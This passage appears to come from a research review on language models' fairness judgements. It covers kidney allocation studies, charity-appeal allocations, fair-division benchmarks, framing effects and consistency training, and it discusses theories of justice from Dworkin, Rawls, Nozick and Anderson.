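Across all 19 configurations, the average rating of responsibility for the behaviour was 4.43, almost exactly the human figure. When Patient B had stopped the behaviour after the diagnosis, ratings of the patient's responsibility for missing out fell by 0.79 points among people and 0.89 among models, but ratings of responsibility for the behaviour itself hardly changed in either group.

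Another set of questions was about who should get the kidney. In every version, Patient B had stopped the behaviour, was unlikely to relapse and could expect to recover as well as Patient A, so there was no medical reason to prefer either patient. Of the people asked, 67.6% chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B and about 29% preferred a random choice. The models preferred a random choice in 82.6% of trials. Models with extended reasoning chose Patient A in 9.4% of trials, and the others in 24.7%. Models also agreed more strongly that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of Patient B's behaviour, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people.

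Llama 4 Scout picked Patient A almost every time and never chose at random. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but it gave the kidney to Patient B in about 20% of trials, which people almost never did.

Models matched people's responsibility ratings almost perfectly in the first set of questions, but the allocation question was in the second set. In that set, models rated Patient B less responsible for the kidney failure than people did (3.89 against 5.17 out of 7). Some of the difference in allocation could therefore come from this lower rating, rather than from models giving responsibility less weight when allocating.

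The version in which Patient B knew the risks gives the clearest comparison. The models rated Patient B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 5.07 on average, close to the human figure, but still chose Patient A in only 24.2% of trials. They judged responsibility much as people did, but usually didn't allocate the kidney by it. Even in this version, though, they were less inclined than people to say it was Patient B's own fault that the kidney went to someone else.

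The test format also made random choice more common. Each session took a model through many versions of the scenario in a single conversation, as in the human study. When Hosseini and colleagues asked each question in a fresh conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%, still about twice the human share. Random choice also remained the most common answer when they reworded that option.

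### What reasoning and information changed

Extended reasoning widened the gap. In the seven models that Hosseini and colleagues tested with and without it, extended reasoning raised the average rating of Patient B's responsibility for the organ failure by 0.36 points and for missing out on the kidney by 0.56 points, on the five-point scale. Yet random choices also rose, from 81.5% to 88.0%.

Most of that rise came from two models. With extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share of choices for Patient A fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five models chose Patient A at most 5% of the time with or without it, so they could not move much further from the human pattern.

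Hosseini and colleagues also examined the written reasoning for 450 allocation decisions by five model configurations. In 279 of them, the model had rated Patient B highly responsible and still chosen at random. In 97% of these cases, the text acknowledged Patient B's responsibility and then gave fairness as a reason to set it aside, so the models probably did not overlook the behaviour. The texts are weaker evidence of what caused the choice, because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. The researchers also sorted the texts with a simple keyword method, and for the two GPT models they had only explanations written on request, not the underlying reasoning.

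Models and people also differed when the researchers varied what Patient B could have known. Patient B either knew the behaviour was risky, did not know but could easily have found out, or had no easy way to find out. People's ratings barely changed across these versions, but the models' average rating of responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.07 when Patient B knew to 2.08 when Patient B had no easy way to find out.

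The models' allocations also changed, with the share of choices for Patient A falling from 24.2% to 7.5%. Among models without extended reasoning, it fell from 37.4% to 12.6% according to the paper's main text, or from 30.6% to 10.3% according to its appendix. Models that ignored responsibility when allocating would have shown no such fall, so some evidently gave it a little weight, though far less than people did.

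The models' ratings were close to Dworkin's distinction between option luck and brute luck. A smoker who knows the risk takes a gamble, which is option luck, while one who could not have known suffers something nearer to brute luck. People drew this line much less sharply, so on this point their ratings were further than the models' from what a luck egalitarian would recommend. Their weaker distinction fits the finding by Cappelen, Fest and colleagues that people hold others responsible even for choices that gave them little real control.

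Bad advice had about the same effect as no access to information. Models excused a patient who had been told that smoking was safe for the kidneys, and it made little difference whether a person or an AI agent gave the false assurance.

The researchers repeated the tests with two other treatments, using smoking as the only harmful behaviour. One was an expensive drug that could extend a lung cancer patient's life by up to ten weeks, and the other was a hip replacement. There were no human answers to compare with. Models picked the non-smoker in 11.9% of lung trials, 16.0% of kidney trials and 23.3% of hip trials, but these differences were not statistically significant across models.

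The higher figure for hips came from a few models. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose at random in every kidney and lung trial but picked the non-smoker in 85% of hip trials. Smoking does not cause the arthritis in that scenario, but it raises the risk of infection and poor healing after surgery. Haiku may therefore have based its choice on the likely result of the operation rather than on blame.

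### Charity appeals

Models did act on responsibility when they had money to divide. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, gave 14 models 600 short requests for help with medical costs, rent or education. Lukk wrote the appeals by hand, modelling them on about 1.3 million real campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe, and varied the reason the person needed help. In one rent appeal, for example, the person

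- gave no particular cause
- had lost a job after months of weak sales
- had quit in the hope of finding better work
- had lost a job because of drinking
- had lost a job because of drinking, but had started treatment and been sober for over 30 days.

Being laid off is brute luck, while quitting in the hope of something better is closer to a gamble that failed. In one task, models saw several appeals together and divided $10,000 among them. An equal share among five people would be $2,000. On average, people whose need had an outside cause received $469 more than people who had made an ordinary choice that went wrong. Those who had made an ordinary choice received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Among people with a stigmatised cause, those taking steps to recover received $795 more than those who were not.

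The typical model divided the money equally in just 3% of prompts when the appeals differed only in the cause of the need, but in every prompt when they differed only in a name that suggested the person's race or gender.

The models' allocations go in the direction that surveys of public attitudes to welfare would predict. Lukk did not ask people to divide money among the same appeals, so these results cannot show whether the differences are the right size. All the appeals also had the same author, so some of the differences could reflect the wording.

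The cause of a person's need can also help predict whether they will need help again. A donor who gives less to someone who is still drinking may blame that person, or may expect the same problem next month. This makes the $795 difference between people who had and had not sought treatment especially hard to interpret. The $469 difference is better evidence about responsibility, because someone who quit a job hoping for a better one is not obviously more likely to need help again than someone who was laid off.

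### Why would the same model do both?

Different choices of models cannot explain the contrast between the two studies, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was in both. Without extended reasoning, it chose at random in every smoking trial in the kidney scenario, but its responses to the charity appeals varied with the cause of need, with an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect.

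A general reluctance to choose between people cannot explain the kidney results either. Hosseini and colleagues compare them with an earlier study by Dickerson and others, in which models also decided who should get a kidney, but the patients differed in age, general health and number of dependents. Models in that study rarely chose to flip a coin. Models avoided choosing only when the patients differed solely in past behaviour.

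The charity results also suggest that language models do not refuse to allocate by responsibility in all cases. The most capable models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, gave the most weight to the cause of need in the charity appeals (1.33 and 1.30 standard deviations), and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave it the least (0.46). The pattern was reversed in the kidney study. When Hosseini and colleagues collected written reasoning, the frontier configurations chose at random in 98% of trials and the lightweight ones in 72%.

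One plausible explanation is that the models learned medical norms. Medical ethics puts great weight on equal treatment and informed consent, and a model could have learned from medical texts that doctors should not punish patients for their habits. That would account for both the random choices and the sensitivity to what the patient knew. But every scenario in the kidney study was medical, so the study cannot separate the effect of medicine from that of other features of the decision, such as that a kidney cannot be divided, the loser may die, and the researchers offered a random choice as one of the answers. Running the same questions about one place on a training course would help.

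Training on human feedback could also have produced the pattern. Raters tend to mark down answers that look discriminatory, so a model might learn to treat everyone alike in sensitive cases. The equal splits by race and gender in the charity study fit this explanation, since developers have worked much harder on those two kinds of bias than on how models treat people who caused their own problems.

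Hosseini and colleagues doubt that such training fully explains the results, because the models also rated behaviour-based allocation as unfair and the gap grew with extended reasoning. These findings are not strong evidence against that explanation, since training that rewards even-handed choices can also reward arguments for them, and a model that reasons at greater length would then produce more of those arguments. A better test would ask one model the same questions before and after its preference training. Lukk suggests using a model with publicly documented training to investigate the equal splits, and the same approach would suit the kidney results.

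### When nobody explains the inequality

Given no information about the source of an inequality, models divide things differently depending on what they are distributing. They usually favour total benefit over equality when allocating objects or tasks, but they often split money evenly.

Suppose one person values a violin at $80 and a lamp at $20, and another values the violin at $45 and the lamp at $55. If the first gets the violin and the second gets the lamp, neither would want to swap, so the division is *envy-free*. It also produces the highest total value, $135. But it is not equal, because the first person's item is worth $80 to them and the second person's is worth $55. Giving the second person an extra $25 in cash would close the gap.

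Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B similar allocation problems and compared their answers with people's. People gave priority to equality, while the models favoured efficiency and the absence of envy. The models also made poor use of money that could have reduced inequality. Part of the difficulty seems to be finding a fair allocation, because GPT-4o and Claude did much better when they could choose from a list.

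In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested three of the same models on thousands of randomly generated problems, typically with five people and 15 objects. They gave each model a table of how much each person valued each object and asked for a fair allocation, without defining fairness.

One of the two main scores for the answers is a relaxed test of envy. It compares how much a person values their own objects with how much they value someone else's, after one object is removed from the other person's pile. A score of 100% means that nobody would still be envious. At 35%, in the worst case, someone values their own objects only 35% as much as another person's remaining ones. The other main score is the total value achieved, as a share of the highest possible total.

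| | Relaxed envy test | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Standard fair-division algorithm | 100% | 86% |

The algorithm maximises the product of everyone's values, so leaving anyone with almost nothing sharply lowers the result. Its allocations had only six to eight percentage points less total value than the models' and passed the envy test every time. The models' scores on that test fell further when some people valued everything more highly than others did, because giving objects to those people raises the total. Framing the problem as objects for people, heirlooms for siblings or machines for company teams made little difference. The models did better on real problems from the fair-division website Spliddit, where everyone's values add up to the same total.

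The same pattern appears when newer models divide tasks instead of objects. In the *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), 20 models distributed tasks among members of a simulated community, and most put the group's productivity first even when this caused severe inequality. The result was different in *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), where a model received money of unstated origin and decided how much to give to someone else. Models tended towards an even split and were more generous than people, though Qwen kept more for itself and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave most of the money away. The models in that game nominally owned the money, so they had a stake in how it was divided.

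A preference for total value gives a model no reason to choose one split over another in the basic $6 experiment, because every split adds up to $6. In the costly version, where an even split destroys $2, a model that tried to maximise the total would leave the winner with everything. It would then be more like the business students whom Preuss and colleagues studied than like the American public.

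### From patients and appeals to wages

The kidney and charity results lead to different predictions about earned income. If models treated the $6 like the kidney, they would divide it evenly after both a contest and a lottery, as egalitarians would, and their source effect would be close to zero. If they treated it like the charity money, they would give less to a worker who had lost through poor performance than to one who had lost by chance, as meritocrats would.

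Neither prediction is very secure, because the losing worker in the $6 experiment has done nothing blameworthy. Cases about smoking and drinking involve deciding whether to penalise someone for a harmful choice, whereas the experiment involves deciding whether to reward someone for doing better. A model could consistently refuse to penalise smokers and still leave all $6 with the more productive worker, just as a person can support both free treatment for smokers and bonuses for good work.

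The two tasks also offer different options. A spectator who thinks merit should count a little can split the $6 into $4 and $2. Hosseini and colleagues offered no equivalent for the kidney, such as a lottery that gave Patient A a two-thirds chance, so someone who wanted to give responsibility only a small weight had to choose between giving Patient A the kidney and giving both patients an equal chance. And while the kidney belongs to neither patient, one worker starts with the $6, so people's reluctance to change the starting split can hide their view of fairness.

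Even a direct test with money will need careful interpretation, because answers from copies of one model may vary less than answers from different people. In the kidney study, the median model gave its most common rating in 63% to 84% of repeated sessions, depending on the question. A group of 300 Americans would include egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians, while 300 copies of one model might nearly all give the same answers. If all the copies acted as meritocrats, their source effect would be close to 100 percentage points, compared with about 38 for the Americans in Almås and colleagues' experiment.

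## Do language models' fairness judgements survive rewording?

Many of language models' fairness judgements change when the question is reworded. In recent experiments, rephrasing a single sentence changed how much some models took from a shared resource. But some edits that look like rewording change the question itself, and a model that gives the same answer to both versions is not necessarily more reliable.

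*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes two prompts that differ only in wording. In both, a model divides $100 with another player. It must give the "allocation for the other player" in one prompt and the "payment received by the other player" in the other. An answer of 40 gives the other player $40 in both cases, so a different answer would be a frame effect. In another version, the other player gets only 25 cents for each dollar the model gives up. An answer of 40 then gives them $10, which is a good reason for the model's answer to change.

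Instructions can also change the task without changing the amount to be divided. In *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026), a model acting as a manager split a fixed pot of 2 units into two shares. The average gap between the shares was 0.55 when its instructions attached no consequences to performance and 0.85 when they did. Even splits fell from 18% to 9%. The new instructions gave the manager a reason to reward performance, so the change is not a frame effect.

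### Is your share acceptable, or would you swap it?

*Fair Like Us* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada. Each participant played one of four pirates who had divided ten pieces of treasure. In one question, the whole treasure was worth $241 to the participant, who received items worth $58, just under a quarter. The other pirates' piles were worth $17, $73 and $93 to the participant.

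Some participants had to say whether their share was acceptable, while others could keep it or swap it for another pirate's. The researchers counted "acceptable" and "keep" as judgements that the share was fair. They then gave each model the same questions in the same order and collected about 1,500 answers from each.

In the main comparison of seven models, DeepSeek-R1 matched the corresponding person's answer least often (55% of the time) and Phi-4-14B, a small open model, most often (67%). The newest model, GPT-5.6-Terra, matched 61% of the time. Random guessing would match 50% of the time, and no model could reach 100% because people given the same question often disagreed.

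The table shows how often people and models judged a share fair. The first two columns cover the "acceptable" question, first when participants saw only their own share and then when they saw everyone's. The last two compare the questions when participants saw everyone's share.

| | Own share shown | All shares shown | "Acceptable?" | Keep or swap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% | 73% | 31% |
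| Phi-4-14B | 36% | 69% | 63% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4% | 43% | 42% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 45% | 43% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 77% | 73% | 58% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% | 25% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 19% | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33% | 19% | 30% | 26% |

People were much less likely to keep their share than to call it acceptable. The two responses are consistent, since someone can accept $58 and still prefer $93. Han and colleagues describe the two questions as different decision problems, not two wordings of the same one.

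GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results for both questions, but this may be because they apply a very strict standard. GPT-5.6-Terra approved every envy-free division, in which no pirate prefers another's pile, while people approved 81%. It approved only 1% to 4% of divisions that met one of three weaker standards, while people approved 39% to 48%. A model can therefore be stable across questions because its answers don't reflect a difference that matters to people.

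The written reasoning of three other models also changed with the question. When they saw only their own share, they mostly checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total. When they could swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. These patterns are only a rough guide to how the models decided, because another model sorted the explanations into categories.

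Showing the other pirates' shares changes the facts, and models responded in opposite ways. Phi-4-14B and Gemma-3-27B approved more shares when they could see everyone's, while the most advanced models approved fewer, particularly when another pirate had a pile they would have preferred. People's answers changed little.

Han and colleagues also replaced the pirates with burglars, siblings, competitors or refugees, and the treasure with a prize or disaster supplies. Envy-free divisions were still the most acceptable overall, but some models' approval rates changed considerably with the story. Gemma-3-27B approved 75% of envy-free divisions in the pirate story and only 49% to 62% in the others. When Phi-4-14B saw only its own share, it approved every share worth at least a quarter of the treasure in the pirate story, but only 27% of such shares when refugees were dividing disaster supplies.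 Phi-4-14B's change is easier to defend, because refugees may need more than a quarter of the supplies.

None of these stories tests the source of inequality. Even when the group had won a prize, all four had won it together, so nobody had earned a larger share. Han and colleagues deliberately left out merit, need and earlier disadvantage.

### Training a model on people's answers

The researchers tried to make two models answer more like people by fine-tuning them (training them further on a small set of examples). They used 1,190 human answers for training and 310 answers to different questions for testing.

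After training, Phi-4-14B's agreement with people rose from 46% to 73%. But much of the gain came from always answering "yes" when asked whether a share was acceptable with all the shares visible. About 80% of people had also said yes to one version of that question, so agreement on it rose from 27% to 80%. Gemma-3-27B did worse overall after training, and its agreement on the two versions of the swap question fell from 70% to 16% and from 58% to 18%.

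Agreement is a poor measure of whether a model represents a group. Suppose 80% of people accept a share. A model that always accepts it will agree with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time. A model that reproduces the spread of opinion, accepting in 80% of runs and refusing in 20%, will agree only

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of the time. A developer who picks the model with the higher agreement rate will pick the one that ignores the minority.

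Han and colleagues set open models to give their most probable answer, which may have contributed to this result. A model that had correctly learned an 80% chance of "yes" would still say yes every time. But this does not fully explain Phi-4-14B's behaviour, because the model also said yes to some shares that most people had rejected. The researchers think the dataset was too small, and do not conclude that fine-tuning can never work.

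### How one sentence changes a model's choice

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of sensitivity to wording. In one of its games, each of four players takes 0 to 30 tokens from a shared resource, which pays less per token as the group takes more. The prompt showed a pre-filled amount, followed by one of four sentences about it. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible answer.

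One of the pre-filled amounts was 26 tokens. The group does best if each player takes about 11.5, and selfish players would settle at about 18, so a model has no strategic reason to choose 26. These were the probabilities that four of the seven models assigned to it:

| What the sentence said about 26 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but you can change it | 98% | 27% | 27% | 62% |
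| Pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 92% | 88% | 90% | 99% |
| Shown by default, but select whatever you prefer | 97% | 50% | 0% | 49% |
| Suggested by the system, but choose what you prefer | 100% | 38% | 90% | 100% |

The last sentence arguably adds a fact, because a suggestion from the system might reflect some knowledge of the game. The first three contain the same facts, yet Qwen3.5-9B went from 27% to 90% to 0%. Someone who tested only one sentence could have concluded that the model nearly always follows defaults or that it never does.

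The researchers measured a default's pull as a model's probability of choosing an amount when it was the default, minus its probability of choosing that amount with no default. Across all seven models and six pre-filled amounts, the average pull was 0.53, 0.70, 0.42 and 0.70 for the four sentences, in the order of the table. In a second game, where players contributed to a shared target, the averages were 0.41, 0.43, 0.15 and 0.32. Telling models to select whatever they preferred gave the weakest pull in both games. Defaults also had less influence when models could choose only 0, 15 or 30.

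A $6/$0 starting split resembles a pre-filled answer, which people also often leave unchanged. So a model that is given only one version of the form could look libertarian because of how that version describes the starting split. However, Montero-Porras and colleagues did not test divisions of money between other people, and they turned off extended reasoning in the GPT models. They also had to leave out Claude and Gemini because they needed access to the models' answer probabilities.

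A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a user's message, can have a similar effect. *Benevolent Dictators?* tested eight system prompts on eight models, giving each model $10 to share with another participant. To reduce the influence of any one phrasing, the researchers wrote ten neutral versions of the request and ran each up to ten times.

Short system prompts, such as one calling the model a helpful assistant, made little difference to most models. A longer one from DeepSeek's chatbot made the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama models noticeably more generous, and one from Grok did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama. Claude's had little effect. (Elsewhere, the paper describes DeepSeek and Llama as largely stable, so it is unclear how much those two changed.)

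These system prompts contain instructions about how to behave, so their effects are not purely effects of wording. They still matter to a business that writes its own system prompt, since instructions meant to set a chatbot's general manner could change how it divides money. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin", which is an effect of wording alone. The researchers also replaced dollars with kilograms of rice, but that changes what the other participant receives.

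### Can developers make models less sensitive to framing?

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed a method called VALIGN that reduced framing effects in three small open models. They tested it on two-option decisions about moral dilemmas, medical priorities, court cases and conflicting duties. They rewrote each decision to emphasise certain values, stress short-term or long-term consequences, or make one option more vivid. The rewrites generally pushed towards the option the model had originally rejected.

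VALIGN combines a change to the prompt with two changes to the model's internal state, the list of numbers that represents what it has read so far:

1. A system prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and to rely on its core values.
2. The researchers ask the model which values guide its decisions and extract a direction, w, from its internal state. They add this direction to the state, h, whenever the model reads a new case.
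3. They find the four directions, v₁ to v₄, along which changes in time and vividness most affect the state, and remove whatever part of the state lies along them.

With α for the strength of the second step, the new state is

h′ = h* − Σ (h* · vᵢ)vᵢ, where h* = h + αw

The table shows how often each model changed its decision after a rewrite. The middle row shows the results of a simpler remedy, telling the model to judge objectively.

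| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Told to judge objectively | 50.7% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| VALIGN | 13.2% | 18.2% | 21.1% |

VALIGN cut the changes by more than half in Llama, by a third in Qwen and by only a sixth in Mistral. In a larger Llama model, it reduced the rate from 86% to 38%. The instruction to be objective raised the rate to about what coin tosses would produce. Hwang and colleagues say such instructions often shifted the models' original answers as well.

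Rewrites that emphasised certain values changed 36% to 47% of decisions, but ordinary paraphrases of the same cases changed 18% to 22%, so not all of the original changes came from framing. Making an option more vivid had no more effect than a paraphrase.

Some rewrites also seem to have changed the facts. One that received the highest possible quality score turned a plan to fund a community's "immediate needs" into a plan to fund its "enduring needs". These are different policies, so a model might reasonably change its decision. A low rate of changed decisions is therefore not enough to show good judgement, and a model could get a rate of zero by always choosing the first option.

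The same problem affects *consistency training*, which trains a model to respond in the same way to different versions of a prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) explains that this rewards stability instead of teaching the model a particular new answer. In one form, described in *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), a model answers several versions of a prompt and then learns to give its majority answer to all of them. This improved agreement across 11 datasets, including on prompt formats left out of training. But if a model splits lottery money evenly under six of ten wordings, this method would push it towards an even split under all ten, whether or not people agree with that split. The majority answer also depends on which wordings the researchers choose, and changing four of them might have reversed it.

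Training for consistency can also teach a model to ignore useful information. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports tests on prompts that contained a hint about the answer. After one kind of training, the share of wrong hints that a small Gemma model followed fell from 58% to 4%, but the share of correct hints it followed also fell, from 66% to 9%.

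This kind of training could remove the distinction meritocrats care about if a developer treated the source of inequality as another detail to ignore. To avoid this, the developer could train the model to give the same answer when only the wording changes, and also include pairs of cases that differ in the source of inequality, with people's answers to each.

### Testing the source and the wording together

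A direct test would combine each source of inequality with each of several equivalent wordings. It could use the $6 case with three sources. In the effort version, one worker gets the $6 for completing more of an easy task, where output depends mainly on time and effort. In the luck version, both workers do the same amount of work and a lottery decides who gets the money. In the assignment version, both workers also do the same amount, but a random draw decides who gets the position that pays $6.

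Each version would appear in perhaps ten wordings. Some could ask how much to give to one worker, and others how much to take from the other. The workers could appear in either order, and the source of the inequality could come before or after the amounts. However, what is fair and what the model would choose are different questions. Researchers should vary the starting split separately, because libertarians consider it relevant to fairness.

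The invented results below show the share of even splits that three systems might produce under two of the wordings.

| System | Wording | Effort | Luck | Assignment | Source effect (luck − effort) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Give | 20% | 80% | 75% | 60 points |
| A | Take | 18% | 78% | 74% | 60 points |
| B | Give | 5% | 95% | 90% | 90 points |
| B | Take | 35% | 65% | 50% | 30 points |
| C | Give | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0 points |
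| C | Take | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0 points |

System A's answers depend heavily on the source of inequality and hardly at all on the wording, as we would expect if it had learned a stable target from a mostly meritocratic population. The source has the same average effect on System B's answers, but rewording the question can triple that effect.

System C could be a consistent egalitarian, or it could be splitting any sum evenly without considering the case. An extra question in which one worker has already received $2 for the same job would help tell these apart. An egalitarian would give that worker $2 of the $6 and the other $4, so that both end up with $4. A system that splits every sum evenly would still choose $3/$3.

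System A might also have learned only to react to words such as "lottery" or "bonus", so some descriptions should avoid them, and the test should include wordings that the developer did not use in training. Researchers could raise the chance that luck decided the winner in steps from 0% to 100%, instead of fixing it as Conlon and Schwardmann did. A meritocratic system should give the loser more as that chance rises.

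The test needs many runs because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If the model chooses an even split in about 80% of runs, the difference between two wordings has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points with 100 runs per wording, and about 3.5 points with 1,000. Researchers should also give people the same wordings, to compare the source effect in people with the model's. As with the kidney questions, researchers would also need to test the model before and after preference training to see where the pattern came from.

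Other studies each cover part of this test. Lukk's appeals for help varied why people were in need, but did not concern pay for work. Damiano Paoli's planned study covers merit and luck with both people and AI agents, but not assigned positions. Han and colleagues varied the story and the question without varying merit.

Other researchers have varied the wording of their prompts, but without telling the model how anyone got the money. *Benevolent Dictators?* used ten versions of its request, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used several equivalent instructions for sharing between $5 and $15. The latter mainly reports the average amount given, which limits the influence of any one wording but can hide differences between wordings. In both experiments, the model also had a stake in the outcome, rather than deciding as a spectator.

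None of these studies tests each source of inequality with several equivalent wordings. Preuss and colleagues' experiment is a good starting point because it already has matching merit and luck cases. Researchers would need to add the assignment case and the alternative wordings, then give every version to both people and models.

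## Should a system follow the majority's view of what is earned?

A system should follow the majority's view of what is earned only up to a point. Developers can learn from that view what most people would accept, which matters a great deal for a system that divides their money. But people can also agree on a division because they have the facts wrong or because they gain from it. Developers cannot simply check the majority's answer against philosophy, because philosophers disagree about whether anybody deserves what they earn.

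### The case for making up for bad luck

Luck egalitarians hold that nobody should be worse off than others through bad luck they did not choose. *What Is Unfair about Unequal Brute Luck?* (Beard, 2019) quotes Ronald Dworkin, who wanted shares to be "sensitive to different people's choices, but insensitive to their brute bad luck", and G. A. Cohen, who wrote in 1989 that the main egalitarian impulse is to remove the influence of brute luck on who has what.

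A luck egalitarian and a meritocrat would both split the $6 evenly after a lottery, but they could disagree about a contest. A meritocrat rewards better performance whether it came from effort or from naturally quick fingers, while Dworkin's view supports rewarding only the effort. In his words, quoted in *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), shares should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", where endowments include natural talents.

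Dworkin asked how much insurance the average person would buy against a disability or a lack of talent if everyone faced the same risk, and proposed paying that amount. He did not propose separating talent from effort person by person. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2022) describes two objections. The first is that people who never bought this imaginary policy made no choice, so it is hard to see how the policy turns their brute luck into option luck. The second is that the average policy might pay too little to meet a disabled person's needs.

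Dworkin let the results of gambles stand, arguing that nobody could really gamble if winners had to repay losers. Christiano (1999) argues that luck egalitarians should not let them stand, because if two people with equal resources take the same risk and only one wins, luck is the only difference between them. The choice egalitarians in the Cologne experiment acted on this view when they equalised between winning and losing gamblers. Christiano largely accepts Dworkin's defence for casinos and bungee jumping, where people enjoy the risk itself. The defence is weaker for someone who invests in a new production method, because they would usually be glad to face less risk.

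Christiano still thinks the different choices people make matter. Suppose two people fall ill, only one of them has insurance, and an ambulance can carry one at a time. Christiano thinks it would be unjust to toss a coin for who goes first, because the insured person gave something up for security, but he thinks justice still requires helping the uninsured person.

Arneson (1999) makes responsibility a matter of degree. On Arneson's view, helping someone is more valuable if they gain more, if they are worse off, and if they are less responsible for being badly off. A simple version would be

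value = gain × weight for being badly off × weight for lack of responsibility

As an invented example, suppose a gambler and a blameless person are equally badly off, with responsibility weights of 0.8 and 1. If each would gain 10 units from help, the blameless person has priority. But if the gambler would gain 15 units, the gambler has priority, because 0.8 × 15 = 12, which is more than the blameless person's 10. Arneson doesn't specify the weights, so a developer who used the formula would have to choose them.

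### Can people be entitled to what they do not deserve?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls questioned whether people deserve rewards even for effort, which luck egalitarians want to reward. His starting point, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that nobody deserves their family, innate abilities or starting place in society. Rawls added that a person's willingness to work hard depends partly on a fortunate upbringing. If that is right, the better performer has no claim to the $6 until somebody sets the rules, and those rules need to be justified.

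Rawls proposed the *difference principle*, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. Under this principle, $2/$2 is the best split in the costly lottery, because the worse-paid worker gets $2 rather than the $0 or $1 they would get under $6/$0 or $4/$1. The principle would also allow the better performer more than half if the prospect of higher pay led that worker to produce enough extra that the other worker gained too. Rawls meant it for society's basic institutions, so applying it to a single bonus goes beyond his theory.

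Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if people deserve nothing that has unearned causes, they can take credit for almost nothing they do. He also argued that people can be entitled to things they do not deserve if they acquired them justly or received them from someone who had. In his best-known example, a million people each willingly pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. Nozick asks what injustice anyone has done, even though Chamberlain may not deserve his talent.

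One reply is that the example assumes the spectators owned their money free of any claim by poorer people, which is the point in dispute. Another is that real fortunes often have theft or conquest in their history. Nozick accepted that such injustices should be corrected but did not work out how.

The "libertarian view" in the experiments only loosely matches Nozick's. The researchers awarded the $6 provisionally, so a lottery winner had no settled right to it, and a follower of Nozick could accept an even split.

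### Does sorting people by responsibility insult them?

In a reply to her critics, Elizabeth Anderson (1999) objects that luck egalitarianism makes people prove that they could not have done better. A low-paid worker would have to show officials that they earn little because they lack talent, rather than because they prefer free time, which Anderson calls humiliating. She would guarantee everyone what they need to take part in society as an equal, and would raise low wages without asking why anyone does a low-paid job. One of her reasons is that these workers free other people to use their talents more productively.

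In Arneson's best counterexample, a rescue team can save only one of three groups: schoolchildren caught in an unexpected blizzard, climbers who knowingly chose a dangerous route, or drunk hikers who ignored warnings. Arneson thinks the climbers and hikers obviously have weaker claims than the children. Anderson would also rescue the children first, partly because adults have special duties to children. But she says that if there were enough rescuers, they should save everyone and fine the reckless afterwards.

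Anderson is stricter about organs, which she supports allocating only by expected benefit, because otherwise gravely ill patients would have to compete over who had lived more virtuously. The models that chose at random in the kidney study were therefore closer to Anderson's view than to the public's.

Anderson's objection applies to the suggestion that a system should ask where an inequality came from. If the system decides who gets help with rent, that question could force people to defend their life choices to a machine. The question is much less troubling for a bonus, since a worker who receives $3 instead of $6 can still live as an equal. Anderson allows finer judgements of responsibility outside the benefits that the state owes its citizens.

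Arneson also objects that a guaranteed minimum gives no guidance about people above it. If a tax change could help either the comfortable or the very rich, he would favour the comfortable. Anderson sees little reason to worry about the gap between these two groups unless the rich can use their money to buy political power or oppress others, though she supports progressive taxes on other grounds.

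### When one person's choice is another's luck

Beard's puzzle about two families tests luck egalitarianism by its own standards. The Prudents work hard and save, while the Imprudents, who started with the same opportunities, do neither. Under luck egalitarianism, the resulting gap is fair. Each couple then has a child. Imp Jr. has a poorer childhood than Little Pru and will probably fare worse as an adult, although neither child did anything to cause this.

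The direct remedy is to give the Imprudents some of the Prudents' money while the children are young. But this makes the Imprudents better off than their choices would have left them, and the Prudents worse off through no fault of their own. The alternative is to leave the parents' money alone and have Little Pru compensate Imp Jr. once both children are adults, which may cost more and work less well.

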